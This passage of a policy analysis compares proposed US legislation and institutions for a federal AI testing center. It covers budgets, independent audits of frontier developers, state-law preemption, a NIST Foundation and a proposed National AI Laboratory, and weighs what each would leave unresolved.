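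The committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026, which is still the last action listed in AIP's bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Like the DNA screening bills, it will lapse if it has not become law by January 3, 2027. Committee approval is only weak evidence that it will become law. The same committee approved a similar bill in September 2024 with endorsements from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), but that bill never became law.

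### The Senate's testbed bill

The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act focuses more on research facilities. A 2024 version would have given the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a legal basis to develop voluntary standards. Senators have since renewed the bill, which would create a prize competition and a program of testbeds, or shared facilities for trying out AI systems, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Testbeds would help the center if they gave it secure computers and realistic copies of systems such as power grids, but they would not give it a right to test a company's unreleased model.

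### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, went much further in a discussion draft they released on June 4, 2026. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner for a bill that would override state AI laws, and Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities had persuaded her to support one. The sponsors wanted comments from experts and the public before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

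The House draft bill would establish the center in law, have it write voluntary standards, and provide $100 million, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Unlike H.R. 9363, it would also impose duties on companies. Large frontier developers would have to publish plans for managing their models' risks and hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to check that the plans are adequate and that the developers follow them. Developers would have to give these auditors sufficient access to company materials. The center would certify the auditors and receive their reports, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

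This would give the government information it cannot demand now. But the center would learn about a company mostly through an auditor the company had hired, which is the weakness of California's proposal for private verifiers. The center would need enough staff to inspect the auditors' work and repeat some of their tests. With its present budget, it could do little more than read their reports.

In exchange, Congress would override state laws on AI model development for three years. The sponsors argue that national rules should be uniform, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) describes state leaders who fear losing the power to limit AI's worst effects. The override would probably cover California's SB 53, including its mandatory reports to the state. Federal audits could not begin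 until the center had certified some auditors, so Congress should keep the state duties in force until equivalent federal ones start.

People who wanted more regulation and people who wanted less both criticized the draft. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Axios noted that the White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

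On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a separate bill that draws on the draft. According to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026), its requirements would vary with the size of the developer and include independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments. The bill would also set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill, so Congress could create duties for companies and leave the center's budget for later. That would be a mistake if the center had to enforce or interpret those duties with $10 million a year.

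The three measures compare as follows:

| | House bill (H.R. 9363) | Future of AI Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center's duties | Evaluate models, support standards, track foreign progress | Voluntary standards (2024 version); the renewed bill adds no known testing duty | Write voluntary standards, certify auditors |
| Money | $20 million a year authorized | – | $100 million |
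| Independence | Commerce secretary picks the director, with no fixed term | – | Auditors work for the companies they check |
| Powers over companies | None | Voluntary standards only (2024 version) | Compulsory plans and audits for large developers |
| Latest status | Committee approved it in June 2026 | Renewed | Draft from June 2026; the FRONTIER Act followed in July |

### A foundation for private money

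The EPIC Act would create a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit that could accept money from industry and philanthropies to support NIST's work. Members introduced it in the previous Congress and again in this one. The government already has similar bodies, such as the CDC Foundation.

A foundation could pay for fellowships and large research partnerships without waiting for Congress to pass a budget each year. IFP supports a foundation to supplement appropriations, which would still have to fund the center's core work. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that a foundation could not provide large technical capacity over many years.

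Through a foundation, AI companies could end up funding their own overseer, and its staff may avoid offending a company whose gift pays for next year's fellows. A foundation should also not be used to get around the ban on companies supplementing federal salaries. Congress could allow AI developers to contribute only to a common fund, require every gift to be disclosed publicly, and bar the use of donated money for evaluating the donors' models. With those limits, a foundation would be useful for training new evaluators, who are scarce.

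### A laboratory outside the civil service

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a National AI Laboratory, the most ambitious answer to the pay problem. It would be a federally funded research and development center, a laboratory that an outside organization runs for a government agency, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. Its staff would not be civil servants, so the laboratory could set its own salaries and hire faster.

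The laboratory would study how to measure AI models, test them for security risks, and help the Commerce Department decide which models or chips need export controls. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which is short of engineers, could use that help. The Federation of American Scientists also expects the laboratory to attract researchers who find company work too secretive, because they would be free to publish. It points out that many senior industry researchers have sought university jobs at much lower salaries.

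A small version with dozens of researchers might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For a full version, the proposal cites Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That is about $186,000 per person for all expenses, roughly half of what IFP allows for one technical employee at the federal center. If competing with AI companies on pay raised the cost to $600,000 per person, the same budget would cover about 217 people.

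Such laboratories take time to set up. The Commerce Department announced its plan for a cybersecurity center in April 2013 and chose the organization to run it 17 months later. If the department announced an AI laboratory in January 2027 and took the typical 18 months, the laboratory would open around July 2028, so it would be a poor substitute for hiring more people at the existing testing center now. The department would also have to show that no existing body meets the need and that it has enough in-house expertise to judge the laboratory's work. The testing center would probably provide that expertise.

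### What more capacity would and would not supply

Mission creep is a fair concern about both the testing center and a new laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that it has been a problem at existing federally funded centers. H.R. 9363 would let the testing center's director take any other action needed for broad aims that include American leadership in AI. A center with $20 million could easily spend much of its time promoting standards and hosting meetings. Congress could reduce the risk by reserving a minimum share of the budget for evaluations.

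H.R. 9363 rules out regulatory powers, so it gives opponents of regulation little reason to fear that a stronger center would lead to licenses for AI models. The Great American AI Act comes closer to licensing because it would make audits compulsory for large developers. However, the draft would license the auditors, and nothing in the published outline makes a developer wait for permission to release a model. A later Congress could use the center's definition of covered systems as the threshold for a licensing law, but it would still have to pass that law, and the government needs a definition to test models whether or not it licenses them.

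The opposite objection, that a larger center would still have too little authority, holds for every proposal that only adds money or staff. An $84 million center could test models more thoroughly, but a developer could still withhold a model or release it before testing finished.

| Proposal | Parts of capacity it would mainly supply | What it would leave unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| The $28 million request | Money, and some staff and tools | Access would remain voluntary |
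| IFP's $84 million center | Money, staff and tools | Authority and independence |
| H.R. 9363 | A legal basis and a few better-paid experts | Compulsory access; political control of the director |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Tools | Access to unreleased models |
| Great American AI Act | Authority, access through auditors, and money | Auditors' dependence on companies; loss of state reports |
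| NIST Foundation | Private money and trained staff | Independence from donors |
| National AI Laboratory | Staff and tools | Authority, access, and the delay in opening |

Money and authority would work best if Congress provided them together. If Congress required audits first, the center would not have enough staff to check them. If it only enlarged the center, companies could stop cooperating whenever an evaluation became inconvenient.

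None of these proposals does much to protect findings from political pressure. Congress could add that protection to H.R. 9363 at little expense by giving the center's director a fixed term and requiring the center to publish a summary of each evaluation within a set time. The center could leave details that would help an attacker out of the summaries and send the full results to its oversight committees in Congress.
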